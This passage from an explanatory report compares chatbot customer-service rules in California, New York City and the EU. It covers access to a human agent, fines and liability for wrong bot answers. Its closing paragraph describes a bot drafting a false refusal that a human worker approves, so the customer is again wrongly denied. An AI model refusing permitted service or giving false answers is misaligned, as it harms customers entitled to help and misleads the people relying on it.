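This reflects the problem the bill's supporters wanted to solve. Assemblymember Zbur's office (2026) described people spending hours with automated systems and facing delays in getting medicines or sorting out travel. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee called the endless loop of automated replies "chatbot purgatory". A district of the Communications Workers of America, a union with an interest in keeping people in these jobs, sponsored the bill.

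New York City's proposal goes slightly further. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection published the draft rules on October 20, 2026. *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots* (Sundaram, 2026) reports that they would apply to any company doing business in the city if technology, including telephone menus, handles all or "substantially all" of the communication. Fines would start at $525 and rise to $3,500 for the third and later violations.

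According to Brinsa's *Your Bot Answered. Nobody Helped* (2026), the draft rules would presume that a company is in violation if its automated system offers no way to reach a person, though the company could argue otherwise. One simple step, such as pressing 0, should put the customer in a queue with an estimated wait. If nobody is free or the queue is unreasonably long, the company could offer an alternative, such as an email address or a callback. The rules were still a proposal on November 17, two days before the scheduled public hearing (WilmerHale, *Don't Try This in New York City*, 2026).

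| Rule | Access to a person | Wrong answers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Not required | Not covered | Applies since August 2, 2026 |
| California, AB 1609 | Within 15 minutes, or an appointment within one business day | Not covered | Applies from January 1, 2027 |
| New York City proposal | A simple route to a person, or an alternative such as a callback | Partly covered | Proposed in October 2026 |

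The New York draft is the only one of the three that deals with what the bot tells customers. A company that promised customer service and then gave unresponsive, irrelevant or "erroneous information" could be committing a deceptive practice. This provision is separate from the right to speak to a person and seems to target companies that repeatedly fail their customers. It is not clear that one confident false answer would count. WilmerHale notes that the city can seek restitution for customers. That could help with small losses that nobody would sue over, if somebody discovers them.

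Even a customer who asks for a person may not get an independent check on the bot. The California statute requires access to a human being but sets no rules for how that person prepares answers or what authority they have. The worker who takes over the coat chat may be in suggestion mode, with the same bot drafting the replies. If it drafts the same false refusal and the worker approves it, the customer will get the same wrong answer again, even though the company has complied with the 15-minute rule.
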